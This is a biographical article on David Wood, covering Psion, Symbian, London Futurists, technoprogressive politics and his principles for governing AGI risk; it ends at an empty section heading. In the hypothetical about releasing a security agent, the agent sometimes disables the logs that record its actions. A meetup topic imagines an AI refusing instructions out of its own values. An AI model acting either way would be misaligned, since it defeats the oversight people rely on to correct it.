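# David Wood: from Psion and Symbian to London Futurists and the risks of AGI

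## From Cambridge to Psion, Symbian and Accenture

David W. Wood (born 1959) is a British software engineer who became a writer and speaker on the future. He worked on handheld computers and smartphones for about 25 years, helped set up the smartphone software company Symbian in 1998, and has chaired London Futurists, a discussion group, since 2008. Infoshare's *David Wood*, a 2024 conference biography, credits him with writing or co-writing 13 books. Much of his current work is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that matches or outperforms nearly every individual human across abilities. He calls the emergence of AGI, and the transformation of human life that would come with it, the Singularity. He approaches the subject from transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits of the human condition such as aging.

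### Cambridge

Wood studied mathematics at Cambridge from 1978 to 1982 and philosophy of science there from 1982 to 1986, according to The Org's *David Wood*. Wood (2019), in *Making real sense of quantum mechanics*, recalled spending four years on the theory's philosophical implications. In a longer post from 2008, he traced the interest behind his change of subject to a Scientific American article by the French physicist Bernard d'Espagnat, which he read in November 1979. D'Espagnat held that quantum mechanics, and the experiments that test it, conflict with the idea that the world is made of objects that exist independently of human consciousness. The experiments measure pairs of particles that have moved apart. The results for the two particles match more closely than the physicist John Bell had calculated would be possible if each had simply carried fixed properties away with it. When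 Wood asked his mathematics lecturers about this, he wrote, they generally advised him not to think about such questions.

He took up the questions anyway as a postgraduate, and in 1985 he travelled to Joensuu in Finland for a conference marking fifty years since the paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen that had inspired the experiments. Slowly, and against his own hopes, he came to favour the "many worlds" interpretation of the American physicist Hugh Everett. It holds that the quantum equations apply to everything, including people, and that every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. In 2019 he still held this view, more firmly than before. According to femtech.health's *David Wood*, his research also covered the philosophy of mind, the characteristics of pseudo-science and the dispute between creationists and Darwinists.

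Wood's four years of doctoral research at Cambridge did not lead to a PhD. He wrote that he "deprioritised" his postgraduate studies for a series of jobs, first as a part-time university supervisor, then as a mathematics tutor at a sixth-form college, and from 1988 as a software engineer. Accounts of his degrees differ. Zonebourse's *David Wood*, a profile for investors, calls him "Dr. Wood" and lists a PhD in science from the University of Westminster. The better-supported account is that he never earned a PhD. femtech.health lists a first-class mathematics degree, the doctoral research, and an honorary doctorate that Westminster awarded in November 2005 for services to the smartphone industry. In his own summary for IEET (2013), the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Wood lists only a Cambridge MA in mathematics and the honorary doctorate, and he would have had little reason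 to leave out an earned PhD.

### Psion and EPOC

Wood joined Psion in June 1988, according to Zonebourse. The physicist David Potter had founded the London company in 1980 and launched the Psion Organiser in 1984. London Business School's obituary, *David Potter CBE*, says the Organiser is widely regarded as the first successful handheld computer for personal information. The industry came to call such machines personal digital assistants, or PDAs. They ran on batteries, were small enough to carry, and held their owners' diaries, contacts and notes.

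Psion's engineers had already begun work on the operating system for their next machines. According to Microsoft's *Symbian 10 things you should know* (2010), they started in 1987 and called it EPOC, for a new epoch. Wood then spent many years building the user-interface software and application frameworks for both its 16-bit and 32-bit versions. An application framework is shared code that gives every program the same menus, windows and ways of handling files, so that people writing a diary or a spreadsheet don't have to start from scratch.

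Wood has used one of those programs, Agenda, to keep an electronic diary on Psion machines since January 1992, when he was testing the new application for the Series 3a, a PDA then in early development. He led the team building Agenda, and he also assembled and integrated the files for each language version. Wood (2018) reproduced entries from the diary in *June 24th*. The oldest entry in the diary records a meeting with Swedish and Danish translators, who needed keyboards that could produce letters such as "å" and "ø". He later wrote that he had no inkling then of how much Nordic phone companies would shape the same software.

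The Series 5 replaced the 16-bit EPOC of the Series 3 family with a 32-bit system, EPOC32. It could handle much larger applications and data files, but users had to do a one-time conversion of their old data. femtech.health describes Wood as the architect of EPOC32 and the head of integration for its "upper layers", which exclude the kernel and the code that drives the hardware. Wood similarly told the journalist Nick Smith that he had been an architect "for many parts" of the system (Smith (2015), in *Interview [Interview David Wood]*). Psion took EPOC32 into the Symbian venture in 1998, where it was renamed Symbian OS.

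### Symbian as a joint venture

Psion almost abandoned the Series 5's software within months of its release, according to The Register's *Symbian, The Secret History* (2010). The alternative was to license it to other manufacturers, but Psion had no experience of licensing. Mark Gretton took on the job of building a licensing business, and Stephen Randall, an outside entrepreneur, brought the knowledge that the company lacked.

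The phone makers had their own reasons for forming the alliance. Nokia's 9000 Communicator of 1996 was in effect a PDA and a phone in one case, but its operating system was ageing and Nokia needed a better one. Lauri Hirvonen, a Nokia veteran, wrote in a comment beneath Wood's *Personal announcement* (2009) that this was how Nokia found EPOC. The manufacturers also feared that Microsoft would do to phones what it had done to personal computers. INSEAD's *Symbian Ltd. and Nokia* (2005), a business-school case study, names competition with Microsoft as the initial driver of the alliance. Potter led the creation of the company and, according to London Business School, brought Psion together with Nokia, Ericsson, Motorola and Matsushita, the maker of Panasonic phones. Planning papers had used the code name "Nova", and the announcement on 24 June 1998 surprised nearly all of Psion's staff.

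Symbian wrote the operating system and licensed it to phone makers for a royalty. Each phone maker adapted it to its own hardware and added a user interface, such as Nokia's Series 60 (S60). Symbian's main owners were phone makers, so they were also its customers, and they competed with one another. Wood has said that one of Symbian's good decisions was to run on a commercial basis rather than as a "customers' cooperative", but its shareholders still pulled it in several directions.

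Several of Wood's biographies, including those from femtech.health and Infoshare, call him a co-founder of Symbian. He was part of the management that started the company. He had been on the leadership team of Psion Software, the division that became Symbian, since 1996, and he sat on Symbian's first operational board. According to the record, Potter and the phone companies had the idea, raised the money and owned large parts of the business. *Blockbuster book lays out the first 20 years of the Smartphone Wars* (2014), The Register's review of Wood's memoir of the company, more precisely calls him "one of the founder executives" and says he was the one who saw Symbian through to the bitter end.

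Wood never held the top job at Symbian. According to Zonebourse, he ran technical consulting from 1998 to 2002, was executive vice-president for partnering from 2002 to 2004, and then headed research. *Desert Island Desktop, with David Wood*, an All About Symbian interview from the time of Nokia's purchase of the company in 2008, confirms the research post. The consultants worked inside the phone makers' projects, helping them turn Symbian's code into a phone that could ship. The partner programmes recruited outside companies to write software for the platform. Wood also explained the technology to the public. Anatolie Papas, Symbian's head of communications for eight years, thanked him for that when Wood left, and although farewell messages tend to flatter, hers describes a specific part of his job.

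Biographies of Wood, such as femtech.health's, usually say that EPOC32, renamed Symbian OS, shipped in half a billion smartphones between 2001 and 2012. *Evolving an Open Ecosystem* (2014), by the innovation scholar Joel West and Wood himself, puts the total at nearly 450 million from 2000 to 2010, enough to make Symbian the most popular smartphone platform of the period. The two totals are compatible because sales continued after 2010. Wood contributed to both, but The Register's reviewer, who had no stake in the matter, also writes of hundreds of millions of phones and a market share that rarely fell below 60 per cent. Half a billion is a fair figure for the operating system's reach, but it doesn't measure one architect's contribution, because more than a thousand people worked at Symbian by 2007 and Nokia sold most of the phones.

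### Why Symbian lost

Symbian had problems long before the iPhone. The first mass-market phone to use its software came four years after the company's launch, and late delivery is, in The Register's words, "the recurring motif" of Wood's memoir. Manufacturers had to do costly integration work because the parts of a Symbian phone did not fit together well. The code that connected the operating system to a given set of chips was often immature or full of bugs. When Symbian eventually reduced its defects and sped up its releases, Nokia could not use the improved software because its own half was too difficult to integrate.

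In December 2012, while drafting the book, Wood published part of his list of the company's hits and misses. The misses included underestimating how much the mobile web browser would matter, not having a version for CDMA (a radio standard that large American networks used), tolerating a fragmented platform, and failing to merge Symbian with Nokia's S60. The hits included letting manufacturers and network operators make their phones distinctive, and Nokia's long-term backing. Those two choices made the company possible but also hard to run, because letting phones differ did much to fragment the platform, and Nokia's backing left Symbian dependent on one customer.

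West and Wood make this argument in an academic paper. Symbian had a strong technical design and plenty of third-party software, but its customers, especially Nokia, limited its control over its own platform. From 2007 it lost market share and developers' loyalty to the iPhone and Google's Android. West and Wood draw a lesson about "asymmetric dependencies and divided leadership", meaning that one partner mattered far more than the others and nobody was fully in charge.

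Outsiders have explained Symbian's decline more simply. In *Rest in Peace Symbian*, a post on the website of the chip designer Arm, Bruce wrote that the platform, which had once held over 75 per cent of the market, failed because it did not innovate fast enough. That is true but incomplete, and Wood's account gives a reason for the slowness. It is much less clear that better governance would have saved the company. One alternative history in Wood's book, according to The Register, has Symbian bringing in more shareholders around 2000, spending their money on its own user interface and so controlling the whole product, much as Google later controlled Android. But even a united Symbian would have had to compete with Google, which could put enormous resources behind Android and did not need it to make a profit.

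Wood criticises Symbian as much as its customer Nokia, though as a former executive he has an obvious motive to blame the customer. He thinks Stephen Elop, the chief executive Nokia brought in, diagnosed the company's malaise well but overestimated how mature Microsoft's Windows Phone was, and damaged sales of Nokia's existing phones by treating Symbian as a dead end. He admits that Symbian's managers had convenient explanations ready when early projects collapsed, and judges that the way they handled customers' urgent requests "almost guarantees that this misalignment will occur". The reviewer had expected self-justification but found the book brutally candid.

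Wood was more optimistic at the time. On 24 June 2008, ten years to the day after the launch, Symbian's staff learned that Nokia would buy the whole company and hand the software to a non-profit Symbian Foundation, which would release it as open source. The analyst Michael Mace called this the end of a dream. Wood replied on his blog that it was the "enhancement of the dream" and made Symbian more likely to become the most widely used platform in the world. Fourteen months after the announcement, the Foundation had released only 12 per cent of the source code. Licensees dropped the system, and outside developers contributed little to it. Wood, who would later become a forecaster, had misjudged the subject he knew best. Looking back in 2018 at the slides from both launches, he saw "a mixture of powerful vision and naively audacious optimism".

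### Accenture and Delta Wisdom

Wood had helped to plan the Foundation and served on its leadership team as "Catalyst and Futurist". By then he was more interested in the futurist part of his role, and he had been organising futurist meetings in London since March 2008. He resigned in October 2009, explaining that turning fifty had strengthened his wish to try something else. He listed the subjects that now attracted him, including energy, climate change, accelerating artificial intelligence, life extension and nanotechnology, and gave himself a few months to find out whether he could be useful in any of them.

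Wood's search first took him back to mobile phones. On 1 June 2010 he joined the consulting firm Accenture, in a unit whose core was Symbian's old technical consulting group, which Accenture had bought from Nokia the year before. In *I'm joining Accenture Embedded Mobility Services*, Wood (2010) looked forward to working again with colleagues from Symbian and even from Psion. He became technology planning lead for Accenture Mobility, a post his biographies equate with chief technology officer. He led a global team that identified emerging mobile technologies and oversaw staged investment in them. He also co-led the firm's mobile health initiative, whose slogan was "Mobility innovation for dramatically better healthcare". These details of his work come from femtech.health's biography; The Register independently reports that he was at Accenture until March 2013.

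Since then he has worked through Delta Wisdom, his own futurist consultancy and publisher. The Org lists him as its principal from 2009, but biographies that follow his career in order mention the firm only after Accenture, which suggests it began in 2013. Companies House's *Company Overview for DELTA WISDOM LTD (07056658)* records his appointment as director on 26 October 2009, ten days after he announced that he was leaving Symbian, and shows no other officer before or since. His farewell post had already given a Delta Wisdom email address. The company therefore dates from 2009, was secondary to his job at Accenture, and became his main business in 2013. That year, in *About this blog*, Wood wrote that after 25 years of smart mobile devices he expected to spend the next 25 on "increasingly smart human beings that radically transcend legacy limitations".

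## London Futurists and technoprogressive politics

By 2013 Wood had spent five years organising public meetings about the future, the first on 15 March 2008. He advertised the early ones through the Facebook group of Humanity+ UK, an association of British transhumanists formerly called the UK Transhumanist Association. In 2009 he moved to the events website Meetup and adopted the name London Futurists. Wood (2015) noted in *100 not out* that an organiser known as "Estropico" had run a similar series since at least 2003.

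As early as January 2010, the British transhumanists held a talk on how to ensure that superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) "doesn't terminate us", according to The Lecture List's *UK Transhumanist Association*. Other meetings around that time covered economics, politics and unlimited human lifespans.

### Meetings, podcast and syllabus

Wood held 34 meetings in the first three years, cut back in 2011 and 2012 when he was busy with Accenture, and then ran 21 a year in 2013 and 2014. By early 2026 London Futurists listed 336 past events on Meetup. An older biography on the website I Am Transhuman gives a membership of nearly 8,000, but this is a poor guide to active support because anybody can join. The four events the group was advertising in January 2026 had between 21 and 32 sign-ups each, though two were webinars with separate registration on Zoom, so their audiences may have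 been larger.

The mission of London Futurists is "serious analysis of radical scenarios for the disruptions ahead". At a typical meeting a guest speaks, Wood chairs and the audience asks questions, but some meetings are less formal. For Friday 13 February 2026, Wood invited up to 30 people to a Fleet Street pub to discuss "freaky" and "fabulous" futures, such as an AI that refuses instructions because they conflict with its own emerging values.

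Since August 2022, Wood has also co-hosted a podcast with Calum Chace, a former business executive who writes about AI. London Futurists lists 137 episodes. The guests in 2025 included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who discussed the gap between what an AI understands and what motivates it, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who wants nobody to build powerful AI until people know how to keep it safe. Otto Barten argued for a conditional AI safety treaty, while Craig Kaplan thinks that a community of AIs and humans could produce a safe superintelligence. In 2026 the hosts turned to economics. Ben Luong argued that automation will end the central role of wages in society, and Steve Keen, a critic of mainstream economics, asked whether economists will destroy capitalism.

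The group's teaching project is the Vital Syllabus, a free online collection of material under 24 headings. The headings run from "Learning how to learn" to "Ultimate futures" and include numeracy, geopolitics, transhumanism and "Landmines", Wood's word for disasters such as one caused by AI.

### The Transhumanist Party UK and Transpolitica

Wood first spoke at an international transhumanist conference in Helsinki in July 2006. An undated speaker page on giant.health lists him as Secretary of Humanity+, the movement's global organisation. In December 2014 he agreed a plan with Amon Twyman, a co-founder of the UK Transhumanist Association, who thought that British transhumanists were not seriously organised. Under the plan, which IEET published, the two men would revive Humanity+ UK and run its events within London Futurists, help to start a transhumanist party, and encourage people to write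 to their MPs about science funding before the May 2015 election.

Wood was one of about half a dozen people who founded the Transhumanist Party UK in January 2015, and he became its treasurer, according to his dw2 blog post *Cutting back, in order to move forward better* (2023). Twyman led the party. Its only candidate in that year's general election was Alexander Karran, a researcher who had lived in Liverpool for nearly all his life and who stood in Liverpool Walton, a safe Labour seat. The aim was publicity, and Twyman argued in *TPUK 2015 Election Announcement* (2015) that people in a safe seat could vote for the party without fear of wasting their vote. Karran won 56 of the 38,403 valid votes, or 0.1 per cent, according to UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Liverpool, Walton on 7 May 2015*, which lists him as an independent. The party was not formally registered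 until later that year.

Alongside the party, Wood headed Transpolitica, a think tank that offered ideas to politicians of all parties. Wood's *Transpolitica Manifesto* (Transpolitica, 2015) came out on 5 March, two months before the election. It proposed moving 20 per cent of the public research money for specific diseases into research on aging. It also called for some form of guaranteed income for people whom automation leaves without work, and suggested testing such a scheme by repeating a 1970s Canadian experiment in several places. Transpolitica also wanted faster approval of new medicines and was willing to explore some human rights for primates and advanced AIs.

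Transpolitica was more relaxed about risk than Wood is now. It rejected the precautionary principle as often self-defeating and preferred a "proactionary" one, under which regulators weigh and manage risks rather than always avoiding them. It named AGI as a technology that could threaten human existence, but believed that sustained innovation could mitigate all such risks "once they are fully understood". Wood has since come to favour a pause in the race to AGI.

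In the autumn of 2016 the party's leader and deputy leader resigned. Britain's first-past-the-post voting system makes it very hard for small parties to win seats, and a party needs policies on many subjects that transhumanists disagree about. Some members had said electoral success could take up to 25 years, by which time the technology would have changed everything they were campaigning about. As treasurer, Wood became legally responsible for the party. He kept it registered, proposed refunds for recent donors and members, and later served two spells as leader.

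By 2019 the party was drafting 16 goals for the UK in 2035. Wood (2019) reported early responses to an online survey about them in *Feedback on what goals the UK should have in mind for 2035*. Zero waste was the most popular goal, with 84 per cent accepting it as it stood. Most respondents also accepted the goal of an average healthy lifespan of at least 90 years or thought it too timid. Only 32 per cent accepted the goal of offering cryonic suspension (deep-freezing people at the point of death) on the National Health Service. The most disliked goal was a "House of AI" to help revise legislation, which 21 per cent called a bad idea. Every percentage in the report corresponds to a whole number of people out of 19, so probably only 19 had replied.

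Wood renamed the party Transhumanist UK and then Future Surge, and considered standing for Mayor of London in 2024. In December 2023 he announced that he would close the party. A mayoral campaign would have cost a lot of money and needed skills he did not think he had. He had also come to accept that a pressure group does better by finding allies inside the existing parties. On dw2 he wrote fondly of the party's ideas but did not credit it with changing any law or policy.

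### From transhumanist to technoprogressive

Technoprogressivism is the idea that Wood kept from these projects. Technoprogressives share the transhumanist hope that technology can overcome human limits, but they think democratic societies have to regulate the technology and spread its benefits. The bioethicist James Hughes has promoted the idea for decades through the IEET, which he co-founded in 2004. Wood sits on its board. London Futurists' *The Politics of Transhumanism, with James Hughes* quotes the institute's website as supporting technological progress "so long as we ensure that technologies are safe and equitably distributed".

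Libertarian and technoprogressive transhumanists want many of the same technologies and defend people's right to alter their own bodies, but they disagree about markets and the state. A libertarian would expect private investment and free choice to produce a life-extending drug and competition to make it cheap, and would see regulators mainly as an obstacle. Wood points out that a company can have good reasons to keep such a drug scarce. In 2019 he wrote that markets fail to price harms such as pollution, so society has to "constrain and steer" them, though he would rather "transcend" capitalism than overthrow it. Many libertarians would support Transpolitica's call for quicker approval of medicines. The two camps differ more clearly on tax and welfare, since IEET (2026) counts universal basic income, progressive taxes and sovereign wealth funds among technoprogressive policies.

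Wood has struggled with both names. When Transpolitica planned a new project for the 2020s, it moved "transhumanist" into the background because the word provoked hostile reactions, and it played down "technoprogressive" as well. He returned to the problem in "The vital foundation", an essay of 17 September 2026. There Wood (2026) listed five charges that people commonly make against transhumanists:

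- They are selfish libertarians who do not care about those left behind.
- They promote miracle cures without enough evidence.
- They are guilty of "scientism", an overly simple view of science that neglects fields such as psychology and sociology.
- They want self-declared experts to override everyone else.
- They would divide the world between an elite with amazing therapies and a majority living on scraps.

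He had fought these charges for 20 years, he wrote, and was now "on the point of accepting that this battle is lost". He now thinks that too many people in and around the movement really do behave and think in these ways. In response, he promotes the technoprogressive strand under its own name.

A change of name would not satisfy every critic. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a scholarly critique, describes transhumanism as a "utopian abstraction" committed primarily to radical technological development, above all of technologies that enhance or enact "intelligence", "in order to solve all other problems". The critique aims to help "down wing" thinkers, who distrust that programme, contest a way of thinking that has reached "the heart of global power structures". The objection is to transhumanism's priorities, so it would still apply if every transhumanist were generous and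 careful with evidence. Wood has a partial answer, since he too denies that technology alone can solve problems rooted in institutions and power. But he still makes the promise of emerging technology one of the two starting points of his ethics, and a down-wing reader would dispute that starting point.

### "The vital foundation"

The essay is Wood's third attempt to write down an ethical basis for technoprogressive politics. He argues that technology needs governance, and that governance needs institutions with real force. Reforming those institutions takes a political movement, which needs a story to motivate its members. Such stories can blind people, so they need ethical limits. Wood does not think that religion, nature or markets can supply these limits, because religious codes conflict, nature is full of parasites and disease, and prices depend on what people can pay. He instead proposes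 commitments that people with different beliefs could each accept for their own reasons.

He starts from two insights. One is that technology matters, because emerging technologies could transform human life within a few years, for better or worse, even allowing for hype. The other is that society matters, because individuals cannot flourish for long without sound institutions, laws and shared beliefs. He draws thirty commitments from these insights, in four groups.

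| Group | Question | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whose interests and which outcomes should matter? | 7 | Share the gains of technology broadly and promptly; treat no group as expendable; protect the option of continued life |
| Evidence | How should people decide what to believe? | 8 | Make conflicts of interest visible; protect whistleblowers; make predictions and update on the results |
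| Governance | Who should hold power, and who can challenge it? | 8 | Hold power accountable; expect the powerful to resist; keep the ability to correct technology |
| Caution | How should people act when harm could be serious or irreversible? | 7 | Count the cost of inaction; demand stronger evidence of safety for catastrophic risks; avoid lock-in |

Wood wants all of this, including the list itself, to stay "corrigible", or open to correction. In a July 2026 draft, he advised people to trust sources of disinformation less. By September he had added that no government, expert community or majority is an infallible judge of what is false.

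The commitment with the largest consequences for AI is "Don't make technology safe; make safe technology". Engineers usually build a product, test it and fix whatever fails. That works as long as a failure during the test stays in the laboratory. Wood worries that an engineered pathogen, or an AI whose goals conflict with human interests, could escape during the test. For such technologies he wants developers to design for safety from the start and then submit to rigorous independent testing. Taken literally, this would rule out the way companies build their most capable AI models today. They train a large neural network on data and then test it to find out what it can and will do, because nobody can predict its behaviour from its design. Wood limits the commitment to cases of potential ruin, so developers can keep building and testing ordinary software in the usual way. He does not explain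 in the essay how to build a powerful AI that meets the standard.

Another commitment is to keep humans able to correct and constrain technology. If a government let an AI run the electricity grid, and it did the job better than the engineers had, an accountable institution would still have to be able to overrule the AI and replace it. This would require trained engineers and manual controls kept in reserve, as well as the legal right to intervene, and the cost would reduce the savings that made the AI attractive. Wood adds that human control is no safeguard if the humans are accountable to nobody, so an off switch that only one company's chief executive could use would also be inadequate. He wants these limits to hold "at least until much stronger foundations of trust and control exist", which would allow AI to be given more authority later.

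### When the commitments conflict

The hard cases are those in which Wood's commitments conflict. Suppose faster AI development would bring treatments for aging several years sooner, but with some chance that people lose control of the AI. Wood would have reason to hurry, because he wants to protect people from involuntary death and wants decision-makers to count the harm caused by delay. But he would also have reason to wait, because he wants much stronger evidence of safety where a failure could do irreversible harm to civilisation.

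The list leans towards waiting, because developers' burden of proof rises with the scale of the possible catastrophe. But Wood does not specify how much evidence would meet that burden, or how many deaths from delay would justify a small risk of disaster. Two people could accept all thirty commitments and still disagree about whether to go ahead. To conclude from the list that a pause is needed, as Wood does, they would also have to agree on how large the danger is.

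Wood expects this objection. He writes that the principles are "not an algorithm" and that none of them automatically overrides the rest. When they conflict, he wants decision-makers to admit it, explain which considerations they gave more weight and why, and leave the decision open to challenge and, where possible, to correction. That is a fair reply, and most ethical codes would need a similar one, but it falls short of the principles with "real teeth" he wanted in July. The principles set firm requirements for procedure, so a laboratory that hid its safety assumptions or punished a whistleblower would clearly be in breach. They are weaker on whether to build a dangerous technology at all, where they mostly identify the issues to debate.

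Wood accepts that ethical agreement is no substitute for power, and that institutions will need resources and leverage to hold companies and states to any limits. For now, he is asking for collaborators and small practical experiments to test the framework.

### The Technoprogressive Opportunity

Two days after Wood published the essay, London Futurists and the IEET opened The Technoprogressive Opportunity, a free two-day conference at London South Bank University. *Nine technoprogressive proposals* (Wood, 2022) describes an earlier international gathering of technoprogressives, where 25 speakers had up to four minutes each. The new conference was more ambitious. In May, the IEET had invited people to London "to chart a global technoprogressive policy agenda".

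London Futurists' *The Technoprogressive Opportunity* sets out a programme of 19 talks on 19 and 20 September 2026. Hughes spoke on strengthening the technoprogressive current, and Mark Robinson of the Oxford Martin School on a future international AI agency. Laiba Rehman of PauseAI UK described moving from research to activism against extinction risk. Aubrey de Grey, who leads research at the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, drew lessons from building a movement for longer lives. Several speakers challenged capitalism, among them Keen and the journalist Paul Mason, author of *PostCapitalism*. Wood was not the only one wondering what to call the movement. In the spring London Futurists had invited speakers to consider "alternative banners" for it, including transhumanism, vitalism and ecomodernism.

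According to the event page, 160 people attended. The organisers set aside half an hour at the end of the first day for the audience to discuss which policies and strategies to prioritise. They do not appear to have published an agreed agenda or declaration since. Wood's next two blog posts were about whether AIs understand anything (23 September) and a survey on AGI and social coherence (12 October).

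## The books and the dispute over the Singularity

Wood worked out the ideas behind his politics in a series of books, most of which he published himself through Delta Wisdom. Counts of them vary with the date and with whether they include collections he edited, such as *Anticipating 2025* (2014). Singularity University's *Principles of Singularity* credits him with ten, and Infoshare's later biography with 13. Danaylov (2022), in *David Wood on the Singularity Principles*, more carefully called him "the author or lead editor of eleven books".

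### From smartphones to superabundance

Wood began with *Smartphones and Beyond* (2014), a memoir of Symbian which looked for lessons that other technology projects could use. In *The Abolition of Aging* (2016) he argued that medicine could learn to reverse aging within a few decades, and answered people who think we should accept aging as natural. In *Transcending Politics* (2018) he argued that technology could improve democratic politics, and that politics had to improve before it could steer technology well.

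*Sustainable Superabundance* (2019) is named after the outcome Wood hopes for, in which technology provides lasting plenty for everyone. He means plenty of energy, food and materials, but also of health, intelligence and creativity. He doesn't expect this to happen by itself, and growth that wrecks the climate would not count as sustainable.

In *A preview of Vital Foresight*, Wood (2021) called his next major book the most important he had ever written. In the 642-page *Vital Foresight*, he argues for "active transhumanism" and presents the coming decades as a choice between global destruction and sustainable superabundance. Kim Solez, a pathologist at the University of Alberta, reviewed it warmly in *Vitality of Intelligence in New Book on Active Transhumanism*, though he had also supplied an endorsement for it. A year later, Wood (2022) turned the final chapter of *Vital Foresight* into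 a separate 286-page book, *The Singularity Principles*.

*The Death of Death*, which Wood wrote with the engineer and futurist José Cordeiro, came out in English in 2023. They argue that science can defeat aging and that it would be right to do so. Wood usually self-publishes, but Springer published this book. He does not appear to have published a new book in 2025 or 2026.

### The Singularity Principles

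Wood wrote *The Singularity Principles* for people who have to make decisions about a technology before they know how it will turn out. In the preface to Transpolitica's online edition, he applies the principles to nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and "cognotech" (technology that alters the mind), and then to AGI. People usually learn from technological failures, but Wood warns in Transpolitica's *Ten essential observations* that some failures would be too large to recover from, and that competition makes them more likely. Companies that expect the winner to gain a decisive lead have a reason to cut corners and hide their progress.

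Techno-optimists want to develop the technology faster and deal with side-effects as they appear. Wood replies in Transpolitica's *Fast-changing technologies* that a technology with more power to do good also has more power to go disastrously wrong. In 2022 he did not think this alone was a reason to slow down, but he wanted people to work harder on anticipating the damage. In Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* he judged that a blanket ban on AGI research would be extremely difficult, and instead proposed requiring developers to match their effort on capability with effort on safety.

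He offers 21 principles in four groups. Many of them return in his thirty commitments of 2026.

| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Goals and outcomes | Ask whether the goal is desirable; count the effects on outsiders; get independent reviews; consult people from varied backgrounds; study everything the technology will interact with; anticipate fat tails |
| Characteristics of the technology | Reject opacity; build systems that withstand shocks; make them checkable before release; make them possible to monitor afterwards; warn users of known risks; explain design compromises |
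| Responsible development | Hold developers to account; punish false claims about products; cooperate on safety; test in simulated environments; maintain human oversight |
| Evolution and enforcement | Win wide agreement on the principles; supply resources where developers fall short; halt development if that fails; write the principles into law |

"Anticipate fat tails" is a warning against trusting a run of good results. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about three results in a thousand lie more than three standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread) from the average. Someone who took one measurement a day would wait over a million years, on average, for a result six standard deviations out. But results follow this curve only when they come from many independent influences. If the influences are connected, they can move in the same direction together, making extreme results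 much more common. In Transpolitica's *Analysing goals and potential outcomes*, Wood recalls the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, who complained in August 2007 of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The bank's fund had done very well for years. Wood concludes that developers should ask both how society would cope with a bad case and whether it could survive the worst one.

"Reject opacity" is about technology that works for reasons nobody understands. Wood points out in Transpolitica's *Solution characteristics* that Bayer introduced aspirin in 1897, but scientists did not know how it worked until 1971. Many AI systems built on neural networks are in a similar position. He would tolerate an opaque system for a while if people can monitor it and correct its failures before they become ruinous, but would reject one if a failure could escalate faster than anyone could step in.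 He also wants proof that an AI's explanation of its own behaviour is accurate, because the system could have made it up.

Under "Maintain human oversight", AI systems may propose a project's next steps, but people must make the final decision on anything serious. Wood's reason, given in Transpolitica's *Responsible development*, is that AI systems are "for the time being" limited in their general understanding. That reason weakens as AI improves, which is when losing control would matter most. His case for overseeing very capable systems therefore has to rest on his other worry, that their aims may differ from ours.

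### Applying the principles to a release

Suppose a company has trained an AI agent that finds and repairs security flaws in software, and its managers must decide whether to release it. They first write down what they want, such as fewer successful attacks on their customers, and consider other ways of getting it, such as keeping the agent in-house and sending the repairs to the software's maintainers. Then they consider the effects on people who never bought the product, since an agent that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Independent reviewers check the company's assumptions. They might point out that if thousands of organisations adopt the same agent, one hidden fault could expose all of them on the same day, the kind of connected failure that creates a fat tail.

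Nobody can fully explain how the agent reaches its decisions, so it is opaque. The company could still run a trial with twenty customers if engineers approve each repair, alarms report odd behaviour and the company can switch the agent off. It would have to warn the customers about known weaknesses. But it could not publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because it would have no way to monitor or recall downloaded copies.

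Suppose the reviewers discover that the agent sometimes disables the logs that record its actions, but the managers want to launch anyway because a rival is about to. Wood requires only that the company take "proper account" of the reviewers' concerns, which does not necessarily give them a veto. If the company refuses to fix the problem, development should halt, but those same managers would have to order the halt.

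Wood's model for halting is Toyota, where any worker who noticed a serious problem could pull a cord and stop the production line. Toyota's executives saw that the stoppages improved quality and so helped the company. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI company that stops may lose to one that doesn't. Wood accepts that some companies will rush on regardless, so in Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement* he calls for laws with real penalties and enough democratic support to withstand the companies' lobbying. He cites the American antitrust laws that curbed the railway, steel and oil giants from the 1890s onward. Neither the principles nor his later commitments set a threshold for how bad a test result has to be before regulators stop a launch.

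### Why the proactionary principle is not enough

In the Transpolitica manifesto of 2015, Wood favoured a "proactionary" approach over the precautionary principle, but by October 2022 he was explaining to Danaylov why the proactionary principle was insufficient. The philosopher Max More, who invented the principle, presumes in favour of innovation. *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005) calls the freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity", and More wants anyone who would restrict it to justify the restriction.

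Wood disputed this way of thinking, without naming the principle, in answering an essay by More on AI risk. *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023) distinguishes harm from ruin. It argues that regulators should often allow local failures, because people can survive them, learn from them and do better. But if a failure could be global, waiting for evidence of harm means waiting too long, because there might be nobody left to learn from it.

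The two men also disagreed about how to calculate the danger. More had listed eight conditions, taken from the writer Rohit Krishnan, that he suggested must all hold for AI to destroy humanity, including that the AI be agentic, uncontrollable, deceptive and self-improving. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all eight is about 0.4 per cent. Wood replied that there are many separate routes to catastrophe, such as an AI being hacked, badly designed or thrown off by a situation its makers never foresaw, and that their probabilities add up. With five independent routes at 2 per cent each, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 per cent.

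Those percentages are only illustrations, but they show how much the estimated risk depends on the method. Multiplying the conditions as if they were independent underestimates the danger, because a deceptive AI is also more likely to be uncontrollable, while adding the probabilities of overlapping routes overestimates it.

More replied in a comment under the post. He agreed that Wood's approach made "a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks, but said he had been assessing one specific scenario of AI doom. He also denied opposing all caution. He would hold AI companies liable for damage, but he distrusted a central regulator, which he thought would almost always do harm, as he believed America's nuclear regulator had.

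More has a point, since his principle does take account of ruin. The version on the website of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones. But it also puts immediate threats before distant ones, and more certain threats before less certain ones. A catastrophe caused by AGI would be irreversible, but its likelihood and timing are uncertain, so these rules conflict over how much priority it should get. That conflict is a better reason to call the principle insufficient than the charge that it ignores ruin.

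### The Singularity Shadow

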